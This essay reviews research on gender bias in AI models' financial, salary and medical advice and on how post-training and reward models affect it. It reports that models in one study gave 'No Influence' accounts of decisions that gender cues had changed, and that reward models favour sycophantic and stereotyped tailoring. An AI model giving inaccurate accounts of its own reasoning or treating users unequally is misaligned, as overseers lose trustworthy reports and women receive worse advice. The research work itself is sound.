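In an early study, Tel Aviv University researchers held 2,400 conversations with GPT-4 in which the user's occupation implied a gender. When the occupation implied a woman, GPT-4's financial advice was less risky and more focused on prevention, and its language was simpler and more patronising.

Occupation is an awkward cue for gender because it also suggests how much people earn and what they know about money. If a user seems to be a nursery teacher rather than an engineer, a model has some reason to assume a lower income and advise more caution, since people with less money can't afford to lose as much. It might also simplify its language for someone who doesn't work with numbers. To attribute either difference to gender, researchers have to hold income and financial knowledge constant.

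Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, avoided the problem by changing only "man" to "woman" in otherwise identical requests to 33 models from five developers. On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into equity funds, which hold shares in many companies. The gap appeared across developers and model generations. It shrank but did not disappear when the request included more information about the investor.

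If equity funds earned four percentage points a year more than the alternative, a gap of that size would cost a woman who followed the advice about 0.07% of her savings each year, or roughly 2% over 30 years. In return, she would take slightly less risk.

Women and men also ask for advice in different ways. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of what users write from the effect of their stated gender. The researchers had about 950 US adults describe their finances and ask for advice on spending and investing. GPT-5.2 answered, a second model converted its answers into figures, and the researchers simulated people who followed this advice every year. Those who followed advice based on women's requests had $60,000 (4.1%) less at age 60 than those who followed advice based on men's. This was mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended that they hold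 2.94 percentage points less in equities.

The researchers then took the 83% of requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They fitted the equation

change in equity share = β_D × (a woman wrote the request) + β_S × (the label says "woman") + δ + ε

where δ restricts the comparison to simulated people of similar age, income and employment, and ε is the remaining variation. The estimate of β_D was −0.96 percentage points and that of β_S was −0.54. About two-thirds of the combined difference therefore came from what women and men wrote, and about one-third from the label.

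The men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while the women wrote more about debt and safe options such as certificates of deposit, which pay a fixed rate for a fixed term. A model that recommends safer investments to someone who asks about them is following the request. But a woman who asks about deposits only because she knows little about funds would benefit from an explanation of why funds might suit her better. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the recommended amounts and the vocabulary of the advice, so their results don't show whether the models would give her that explanation.

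The effect of the label is small compared with the random variation in the advice. When the researchers sent the same request five times, the recommended equity share typically varied by 6.5 points (one standard deviation), about 12 times the effect of the label. The effect is also smaller than the 1.8 points Foltyn and Olsson found, perhaps because real requests contain more information about the investor.

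Quartz (2026) describes a study by the finance professors Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini in which some chatbots gave identical advice whether a white man, a white woman or an African American man headed the household, while others gave different advice. The advice varied much more between platforms, with recommended emergency savings ranging from $19,500 to $37,500.

### Assumptions about a user's finances

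A model might give women more cautious advice because it assumes that they have less money. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, had GPT-4o advise invented Indian users and estimate their wealth, income and savings before and after they followed the advice. The requests didn't include these amounts, so the model had to guess them. Its estimates of starting resources averaged about 265,000 rupees for men and 165,000 for women. The medians were much closer, at 27,000 and 25,000, so most of the gap between the averages must come from a minority of profiles with very large estimates, mostly for older users.

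When the request also named the user's district, men's average starting resources were only 2.5% higher than women's. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies less on gender when it knows where someone lives. But the profiles with a district were all of 25-year-olds, while the others ranged from 18 to 70, and the gaps were especially large at 70. Among 25-year-olds without a named district, women and men already had equal median starting resources. Age could therefore explain most or all of the reduction in the gap.

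The profiles that include a district are more useful for comparing the advice, because the women and men in them started with similar average incomes (9,300 and 10,000 rupees a month). GPT-4o predicted that following its advice would raise women's average income by 7,300 rupees, to 16,600, and men's by 9,800, to 19,800. The model may have recommended less ambitious steps to women, or recommended similar steps and predicted smaller gains for women.

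### Salary targets

The largest recent study of career advice found that models recommended lower salary targets to women. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent models 86,000 requests for help with negotiating a job offer. In their first experiment, 6,000 open-ended requests stated the user's gender, age (35 or 45) and one of three professional occupations. The average recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

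The second experiment put 20,000 requests to each of four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all recommended significantly higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, and Cohen's d from 0.14 to 0.56. The average gap was $5,820, but without Claude it works out to about $2,450, close to the result of the first experiment. Born and colleagues put more weight on the consistent direction of the gap than on its average size.

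All four models also suggested a wider salary range for men. Claude's ranges, for example, averaged $60,596 from bottom to top for men and $53,704 for women. The researchers interpret this as greater flexibility for men, but part of the difference may come from the higher targets, since a range of 15% either side of a target is wider in dollars when the target is higher.

The first experiment is the better test of first-person fairness because users stated their own gender, whereas a request that uses names and pronouns could be about someone else. By design, its requests included little information about the candidate, which probably made the gap larger than it would be for a user who described her experience and current pay.

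Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, had found that earlier models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, gave women substantially lower salary figures in some cases. They asked the models what opening salary to request for junior and senior jobs in five fields in Denver, 30 times for each kind of user, and told them to reply with only a dollar figure.

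Of the study's 400 comparisons between kinds of user, 111 (27.8%) were significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. However, only 40 of the comparisons concerned gender. For each job and model, one compared women with men, six compared ethnic groups, and three compared expatriates, migrants and refugees. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of how often models treated women differently.

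Recommended salaries can also depend on details that seem a poor guide to what someone should earn. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), an earlier test of ChatGPT, found that the average recommendation was $112,000 for Harvard graduates and $105,000 for Berkeley graduates. The average was also $105,000 for graduates of "Cambridge State University", which the paper classes as a diploma mill. A model can evidently produce a precise figure without carefully assessing what the candidate could get.

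Recommending a lower target is probably worse advice, but it may come with just as much explanation. Sorokovikova and colleagues could not test whether it does because the models in their study gave no reasons.

### What to negotiate besides pay

Born and colleagues also examined which employment terms the models told people to negotiate. In the first experiment, 80% of the mentions of childcare support appeared in advice to women, while 89% of the mentions of client engagement appeared in advice to men. Standard terms such as retirement and health benefits were about equally common for both. These percentages are shares of mentions, so they don't show how often a typical user would see the difference. For example, if only 100 of the 6,000 answers mentioned childcare support, 80 of the 3,000 answers to women would include it.

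In the second experiment, the models ranked the same 25 terms for every candidate. The table shows the largest differences as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a higher ranking were twice as high for women, and a ratio below 1 means the term tended to rank higher for men.

| Employment term | Odds ratio, women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
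| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

In all, 10 terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. These differences are not 24 separate biases, because moving one term up a list pushes others down. If a model raised remote work from twelfth place to eighth for women, four other terms would each drop a place, even if gender had no direct effect on how the model ranked them.

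The pattern nevertheless follows a familiar stereotype. The researchers had 500 US adults rate how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregivers, the higher the models tended to rank it for women relative to men (an absolute rank correlation of 0.71). Similarly, the professionals whom Gallen and Wasserman studied raised work/life balance more often with women than with men when asked only a broad question.

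One objection is that the models may be predicting what women want, since women may value flexibility more than men on average. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to someone who has expressed no preference is discrimination even if the average is correct. They also cite evidence that women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms become more alike when people see the long-term cost in pay. One practical test of substance may therefore be whether an answer that recommends flexible hours also explains what the user might give up for them.

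The researchers argue that the models changed which goals stood out rather than simply giving women less information. This is plausible because women heard more about some terms and less about others. But the ranking task gave everyone the same 25 terms, and counting terms in the open-ended answers does not show how well the models explained them.

### Results in women's favour

When Kearney and colleagues placed real conversations before questions about pay, Llama 3 recommended slightly higher starting salaries to women than to equally qualified men. The largest difference they found between any groups was just over $400, much less than the gap in men's favour that a later 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed in the Harvard and MIT study. The two studies also used different cues, and earlier conversations reveal gender less directly than names and pronouns do. The direction of a gap in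 one test therefore does not reliably predict its direction in another.

Women also had an apparent advantage in a marking test by Sorokovikova and colleagues. Users who described themselves as male or female answered multiple-choice questions and asked whether they were right. Wherever the gender difference was significant, the model accepted women's answers more often, including when they were wrong. This leniency helps when the answer is right, but a woman whose wrong answer is accepted misses the correction. It resembles the inflated marks that students gave a female writer in the feedback experiment by Jampol and Zayas. The models could reply only "Yes" or "No", so it is unclear whether a full explanation would have exposed the mistake.

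### Medical advice

In medicine, the cautious advice is often to see a doctor. If a model told women more often than men to manage their symptoms at home, it would be giving women less cautious advice, the opposite of the pattern in investing.

According to MIT News, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) found in *The Medium is the Message* that models' treatment recommendations depended on medically irrelevant features of a patient's message, such as gender, tone and typing. Gourabathina points out that developers often test models on medical exam questions, although people use the models for different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is. Exam questions describe patients in a uniform clinical style, so they would not reveal a problem with how a model responds to a hesitant or untidy message.

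*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how models and clinicians decide whether a patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needs further clinical resources. When gender or writing style changed but the medical facts stayed the same, the models changed their recommendations more than the clinicians did. This makes it harder to defend the models' behaviour as ordinary medical judgement, but it does not necessarily mean that women received worse advice.

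Kearney and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 whether users should seek medical attention for various symptoms. A doctor had confirmed that the right answer did not depend on the user's demographic group, but the models' answers to some questions still differed significantly between women and men. Across all the medical questions, though, the consistent differences the researchers describe involved ethnicity, age and non-binary users, not women compared with men.

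The method probably exaggerates how often gender matters in ordinary medical questions, because the researchers chose the questions on which each model's answers were most uncertain, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer. The average effects they plot are also small, roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds. An effect of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of advising a visit to the doctor to about 52.5%.

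### Reasons and warnings

Most of these studies compared recommendations. The table groups them by what they measured.

| What the study measured | Studies | Result for women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended investments | Foltyn and Olsson; Choukhmane and colleagues | Slightly less in equity funds |
| Recommended salary | Born and colleagues; Sorokovikova and colleagues; Kearney and colleagues | Usually lower, but slightly higher from Llama 3 in one study |
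| Medical recommendations | *The MedPerturb Dataset*; Gourabathina and colleagues; Kearney and colleagues | Sensitive to gender, with no consistent gap in the study by Kearney and colleagues |
| Amount of text or information | Mahajan; Prabhune and colleagues | Almost the same on average |
| Warnings | Mahajan; Prabhune and colleagues | Slightly fewer in one study, more in the other |

Mahajan is the most useful source here because it measured all three aspects of the same answers, though only crudely. In the main comparison, GPT-4o's answers averaged 348 words for women and 349 for men, even though the sums it predicted they would have differed greatly. As with the two C++ answers, the equal length doesn't show that the reasoning was equal.

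A woman could get a safer recommendation than a man, but with fewer warnings. Words such as "risk", "loss" and "financial advisor" appeared in 53.3% of answers to women and 57.4% of answers to men. This difference could be due to chance, but two larger sets of answers showed significant differences in the same direction. This is probably because answers to men mentioned stocks and other risky assets more often, and there is more reason to mention losses when recommending shares.

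The same keyword search also found that answers to women more often mentioned credit or debt (28.8% against 20.5%), government schemes and family members. Words connected with financial literacy, such as "learn" and "understand", were about equally common in answers to women and men. A judge model, by contrast, reported that GPT-4o steered women towards basic financial literacy and men towards investing and building wealth. It flagged bias in at least 94% of the pairs of answers in every group of users, but that rate is hard to interpret because there is no baseline showing how often it would flag two answers to the same user.

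Prabhune and colleagues report in an appendix that models more often told women to consult a professional. This advice can be valuable when a question is serious, but it can also replace an explanation the model could have given. To tell which happened, a researcher would need to check whether the answer also explains the likely causes and the options.

### When gender should change the answer

The best answer sometimes depends on the user's gender. If a woman of childbearing age asks about abdominal pain, the answer should usually include a question about pregnancy, and leaving it out for the sake of equal treatment would make the answer less complete. Gender doesn't matter in the same way for a sprained ankle. Career advice can also depend on gender, for example when the user asks about maternity leave. Women's longer average lifespan affects how much they need for retirement, but it is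 not an obvious reason to hold fewer shares.

Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which questions should get the same answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models' triage recommendations with physicians', changes only gender details that should not affect the decision. This makes any difference easier to interpret, but this kind of test can't show whether a model adjusts its advice properly when gender does matter.

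Models may not judge consistently whether a patient's gender matters. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) gave each model a female, male or unspecified persona and asked whether the patient's gender was relevant or necessary in various cases. The small Llama 3.1 model considered it relevant in 23.1% of cardiology cases with a female persona and 30.8% with a male persona. These percentages correspond to three and four cases out of 13, so the number of cases seems to have been very small. GPT-4.1 was more consistent across personas.

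On questions about infectious diseases, both models judged the patient's gender necessary more often than relevant when the persona was unspecified. This is inconsistent, because anything necessary to a decision must also be relevant to it. A model this unreliable about when gender matters could give a woman an unnecessary remark about hormones in one answer and omit an important question about pregnancy in the next.

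## Whether post-training removes, hides or enlarges the differences

During post-training, developers teach a model how to answer people, which could remove an explanation gap or create one. The two most direct tests suggest opposite effects. OpenAI found that harmful gender stereotypes in answers became several times rarer after reinforcement learning. Meta found that reinforcement learning made a small model's answers depend more on the race or gender mentioned in the request. Neither team counted the causes and mechanisms in answers to women and men, and no one seems to have published a test that compares those counts before and after post-training.

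### OpenAI's comparison

Eloundou and colleagues tested four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models after supervised fine-tuning and again in their finished form. They used a random sample of chats and 18 kinds of task, chosen partly because they had shown bias. The tasks included debugging code, giving medical advice and writing stories. The finished models' answers had fewer harmful gender stereotypes in every case, by a factor of roughly 3 to 12, as judged by GPT-4o. A line fitted to the rates before and after reinforcement learning has a slope of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.24), so a task with harmful stereotypes in 1% of pairs of answers before reinforcement learning would have them in about 0.2% afterwards.

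This is good evidence that something OpenAI did after fine-tuning made stereotypes rarer. Eloundou and colleagues mainly credit reinforcement learning, but say other measures at the same stage may have helped. They also cite earlier work led by Ethan Perez that reported fairness gains from post-training in a different setting.

The comparison doesn't cover post-training as a whole, because the earlier versions had already been fine-tuned. If fine-tuning had introduced some of the stereotypes, reinforcement learning might only have removed what fine-tuning added. According to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), age bias in the hiring decisions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, grew significantly worse during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed in the later stages. That is one model and a different bias, but it shows that a comparison starting after fine-tuning can miss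 an earlier increase in bias.

Some of OpenAI's improvement may also have come from greater accuracy. When asked "What is 44:4", the unfinished GPT-4o mini told Anthony about chromosomes and a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants. The finished model gave both of them the right answer. Correcting the arithmetic removed the stereotype because a question with one short answer leaves little room for stereotyping. A technical question can have many correct answers of different depths, so greater accuracy doesn't necessarily close an explanation gap.

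### Names in Memory and in custom instructions

Developers can also change how a model uses a name by editing the instructions that accompany each chat, without retraining the model. At the time of the OpenAI study, ChatGPT could get a user's name from Memory, which saves details from earlier conversations, or from custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. It had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats.

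OpenAI published the hidden message that accompanied custom instructions. It told the model that the user's profile was "not relevant to 99% of requests". It also told the model to consider how closely each request related to the profile, and to acknowledge the profile only if the connection was direct.

Harmful stereotypes were about 2.15 times as common when GPT-4o mini got the user's name from Memory as when it got the name from custom instructions. Across the 66 tasks, the rates under the two methods were closely correlated (0.94), so the source of the name seems to have affected how common the stereotypes were more than which tasks they appeared in.

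It is unclear whether the sentence about 99% of requests explains the difference between custom instructions and Memory, because the two also present the name differently, and Eloundou and colleagues did not report a test of custom instructions without that sentence. Removing it and sending the same requests again would be an easy way to measure its effect. Even if the sentence works, it applies only to the profile, so it would not stop a model from reacting to a name in a CV that the user pastes into the chat, or to the user's writing style.

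### Associations that survive post-training

A model can stop producing stereotypes without losing the associations behind them. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed these associations through more than 780 saved versions of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured whether a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians "lazy", than to the same sentence with "diligent" instead. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this preference rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed fairly stable, and post-training changed it only slightly.

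To see whether post-training had altered the underlying activations, Yahia and colleagues added noise to the words that named a group, which weakened the preference. They then restored the original activations at one point in the model and calculated

recovery = (restored preference − disrupted preference) / (original preference − disrupted preference)

For example, if the noise reduced a preference from 0.10 to 0.02 and the restored activations brought it back to 0.08, the recovery would be 75%. Activations from a model before post-training restored the preference in the post-trained version about as well as that version's own activations did, and the reverse was also true. The two versions therefore seem to store the association in much the same way.

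Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to act during pretraining to reduce bias effectively. That goes further than their results, because they measured the probabilities of ready-made sentences, not a chatbot's answers. The causal tests also used models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's results show that answers can change a good deal.

Post-training can also introduce a new difference. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined 19,200 stories about workers, written by a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model at four stages of training. When the request stated the worker's gender, the pretrained model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. Post-training raised the variety of stories about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, but raised the variety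 of stories about women by at most 0.27. By a rough calculation from these figures, stories about women were at least 0.2 standard deviations less varied than stories about men after every stage of post-training.

The requests may explain part of this change, because the pretrained model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. The stories are also about invented workers, not users. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that post-training affects both genders alike. Its effects on stories about women and men were much more similar when the model chose the gender than when the request specified it.

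### Whether training hides the association

If post-training hid an association, a model would avoid the stereotype when a cue was obvious but still act on it when the cue was subtle. The best-known evidence for this concerns race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) presented models with the same message in African American English and in standard American English, for example "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. It also tested what the models said when asked directly about African Americans.

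They then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the question named the group. When dialect was the only cue, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The comparison used only nine prompts for each model, so it could have missed a modest improvement, but not one as large as the improvement on direct questions.

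In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report an even sharper contrast in Llama 3 (70 billion parameters). After post-training, the model endorsed 8.1% of statements that linked "black" with guilt, weapons and negative traits, down from 49.6%. But when it had to match the words "black" and "white" with such things, it chose "black" 91.4% of the time, up from 64.1%. An unbiased model would choose it about half the time.

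The researchers' explanation is that the post-trained model read "black" and "white" as colours, so the safeguards it had learned for race did not apply. But some of the increase may reflect ordinary colour symbolism, as in "blacklist", which would be less alarming. The model made almost the same choices (93.6%) when the request said that the words were colours. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model chose the Black name only 38.5% of the time.

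The evidence on gender only loosely matches the pattern from dialect. If post-training mainly hid the association, a statement such as "I am a woman" should have less effect than a subtle cue. Van Koevering and Field's results partly fit this, since writing style changed the drafts and names did not. Mirroring could also explain that result, though. In the feedback on school essays, stated labels had larger effects than names, and in the OLMo stories the new difference appeared only when the request stated the gender.

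Small, informal experiments on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 suggest that post-training may instead teach models when to use an association. In fiction, the models readily made surgeons men and nurses women, and gave a character named José an income of about $42,000 and one named Wei about $111,000. When users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for everyone. The models gave the same advice whether a request was signed Emily or Michael, but the advice changed when the user wrote "I am a woman."

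On matters of taste, by contrast, a cheerful book request with an emoji led to more romance recommendations, while a blunt one led to more science fiction and thrillers. When asked the user's gender, the models tended to identify the cheerful user as a woman. But an emoji may suggest a light-hearted reader of either gender, so the recommendations may not have depended on that inference.

One test tried to separate what a model infers about users from what it does. Gemini recommended salaries of $147,500 and $145,000 to two users, then estimated their current incomes at over $800,000 and about $85,000. It was asked about income only after giving the advice, so it may not have formed the estimates until then. The test also collected few answers. None of the 40 about chest symptoms dismissed the problem, but a failure that occurs 5% of the time might not appear in 40 answers. Born and colleagues,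 however, used tens of thousands of requests and found gaps in salary advice from other recent models.

If models do treat taste and money differently, it is unclear whether they would treat technical explanations more like taste or more like money. Suggesting a lower salary target to a woman looks like discrimination, and developers have good reason to train it away, but giving her a simpler explanation of a null pointer can look like helpful tailoring.

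### Whether models can report the influence of gender

Asking a model whether gender affected its answer is not a reliable check. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026) gave seven models dilemmas in which two people each proposed a course of action. Swapping the two people's genders changed the models' decisions in 8.1% of cases on average. Between 69% and 99% of each model's changed decisions favored the woman's proposal. Random instability would not favor women so consistently.

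The models also had to label whether gender had influenced their decisions. Among pairs in which the decision changed, the share with at least one "No Influence" label ranged from 4.9% for Llama 3 8B to 100% for GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Max. These labels may mostly reflect each model's default answer rather than concealment, since all of GPT-4o mini's reported labels were "No Influence" and the two Llama models chose "Indirect Influence" about nine times in ten. The labels are informative only if a model uses them differently when gender has changed its decision than when it hasn't.

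All seven models had gone through post-training, so the experiment cannot show whether post-training made them more likely to deny an influence. It also concerned people in a story, not users, but it does show that a developer would learn very little from a chatbot's assurance that it treats everyone the same.

### How reinforcement learning can widen a gap

The Meta experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing depth before and after reinforcement learning. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on conversations that did not refer to people. They then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps on pairs of requests that differed only in race or gender and should have received equivalent answers. The person named in a request was sometimes the user and sometimes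 someone else.

Three judge models scored the answers on whether the main advice would stay the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same level of ability, whether the tone was the same, and whether it avoided needless remarks about race or gender. Reinforcement learning raised the reward model's helpfulness score but lowered all four of these scores. The first two matter most here, because an answer that assumes less ability may well leave out the mechanism.

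However, each judge saw only one answer, was told which group it was for, and had to imagine the other group's answer. This may have led the judges to report bias too readily, as GPT-4o did when it was told which group had received which answer. That alone would not explain why the scores fell during training.

Several differences between the experiments could account for the conflict with OpenAI's result. The Meta model started out unusually even-handed, so it had more room to get worse. Every request in its reinforcement learning mentioned race or gender, whereas far fewer must do so in ordinary training. And the Meta baseline rewarded only general answer quality, while OpenAI may have taken other steps to reduce bias. The experiments are compatible because reinforcement learning makes answers more like whatever is rewarded, which can be either equal treatment or tailoring.

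A reward model is a model that scores answers and stands in for human raters. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one, according to

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ converts the difference into a probability. To test one such model, Demir and colleagues took answers that contained no gendered words and scored each under both versions of the request, one about a man and one about a woman. The table shows how much higher the same answer scored under the man's version.

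| Version the answer was originally written for | Average advantage under the man's version |
|---|---|
| Man's | 0.379 |
| Woman's | 0.088 |

The average of the two figures, about 0.23, is a general preference for the man's version. Half the difference between them, about 0.15, is a bonus for answers that match the version they were written for. With a bonus of that size, the reward model would predict that people prefer the matching answer 53.6% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good.

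Only the bonus affects training. In the method Demir and colleagues used, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to one request, and the training signal for each is

(score − average score for that request) / spread of the scores for that request

If every answer to the woman's request scores 0.23 lower, the average falls by the same amount, so the difference disappears when each score is compared with the average. A bonus that goes only to some answers does change which ones rank highest. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward model scored answers to Rodrigo slightly higher when they explained the null-pointer mechanism, and answers to Carolina slightly higher when they gave reassuring steps. Training would make the mechanism more likely to appear in his answers and less likely to appear in hers. Because training repeats this many times, a slight preference in the scores can become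 a consistent pattern in the answers.

Other studies suggest that more than one reward model has this problem. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a test that adds "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of an answer and checks whether the reward model's preferences change. Demir and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the preferences do change. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to adopt a particular group's preferences was not enough to fix this.

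Such preferences may come partly from the human raters, but this is hard to check because, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out, developers reveal little about who rates the answers in most of these datasets. Raters could mean well when they reward tailoring, for instance by choosing a gentler answer for someone who seems unsure. They can also easily overlook a cause that an answer leaves out, because they judge the text in front of them.

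Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could have a similar effect. Demir and colleagues cite evidence that reward models favour answers that agree with a user's stated views. A user who hedges might therefore get agreement and encouragement when a correction would help more. Personalisation adds to the risk because it gives the model more details to react to, though those details can also improve an answer, for example when a user has said she already knows C++.

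### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to withhold the user's gender from the model or tell the model to ignore it. Telling models not to guess gender worked well in DAIQ, the study of neutral questions, but a model that names no gender may still respond differently to gender cues. A model that did ignore gender would mishandle requests where it matters. Low bias also doesn't show that a model is useful, since, as Eloundou and colleagues note, a chatbot that never replied would have no name bias.

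Rewriting a request before the model answers it can remove a name or a sentence such as "I'm a woman". This takes extra computation and can change the request. For example, removing a hedge might turn a question into a demand. Demir and colleagues describe a related approach in which developers train the model to answer every version of a request as it would answer the version without the cue. This assumes that such a version exists and that the model already answers it well. A version without the cue exists when the cue is a name, because the request still reads naturally after the name is deleted, but not when the cue is writing style, because every request is written in some style.

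Steering changes the model's activations instead. Sun and colleagues replaced a smaller Llama 3 model's activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a text that was clearly about race, and the share of biased associations fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This method adds information about race rather than removing it, and no one has shown that it would improve explanations for women. Steering also requires access to the model's activations and can have side effects, such as the formatting errors in Van Koevering and Field's test.

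Demir and colleagues changed the training and compared four methods, each linking the answers to the two versions of a request in a different way.

| Method | What it does | Main remaining faults |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Makes the probabilities of the next word similar for both versions | Short remarks about race or gender in otherwise similar answers |
| Reward Symmetrization | Averages an answer's scores under both versions | Whole paragraphs of needless remarks |
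| Reward Expectation Matching | Makes the average scores for the two versions similar | Remarks about identity, and some changes in the advice |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Does the same, but scores both sets of answers under the same version | Mostly needless remarks and disclaimers |

The first method did well on multiple-choice tests of fairness but much worse on open-ended answers, which is a good reason not to rely on multiple-choice tests. The second method is flawed because it averages the scores from the two versions. An answer that scores 10 under one version and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

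The third method adds a penalty to the training:

penalty = ½(μ₁ − μ₂)²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores for the two versions. But the reward model gave even identical answers about 0.23 more under the man's version, so this method can penalise a difference that is not in the answers. The fourth method removes that error. It takes the answers written for the man, changes words such as "he" to "she", and scores them under the woman's version alongside the answers written for her. It then repeats the comparison the other way round.

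The fourth method got the best scores from the judges and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but it left the model less even-handed than it had been before reinforcement learning. Doubling the weight of the penalty improved one measure of bias further but lowered helpfulness and the judges' scores. Each training run took about 30 hours on three GPUs, which is little for a large company, though larger models would need more computing.

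The method can also miss differences in explanations, because a reward model reduces each answer to one number, and two sets of answers can have the same average score for different reasons. If women got more encouragement and men got more detail about mechanisms, the average scores could match even though the women's explanations were less substantive. A developer who wanted equally substantive explanations would need a reward that scores causes and specifics separately from tone.

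Developers could also train models to fit an explanation to the knowledge a user's question shows, regardless of gender. Beginners would still get simpler answers and experts more technical ones. But models can mistake hesitation for ignorance, so the training examples would have to include questions from hesitant experts and confident beginners.

### What developers would have to commit to

OpenAI's continuing name tests are a real commitment to checking for harmful stereotypes, but they do not extend to the depth of explanations.

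Anyone promising equal explanations would also have to specify which requests the promise covers. Demir and colleagues had a model sort 2,582 pairs of requests under rules they developed with experts. About 67% called for equivalent answers and 15% for answers that took race or gender into account. Either approach was acceptable for the remaining 18%, such as requests for advice before a blind date. The researchers plan to release the pairs but not their scoring rules, because they do not want to present their judgements as the correct ones. Most technical questions should clearly call for equivalent answers.
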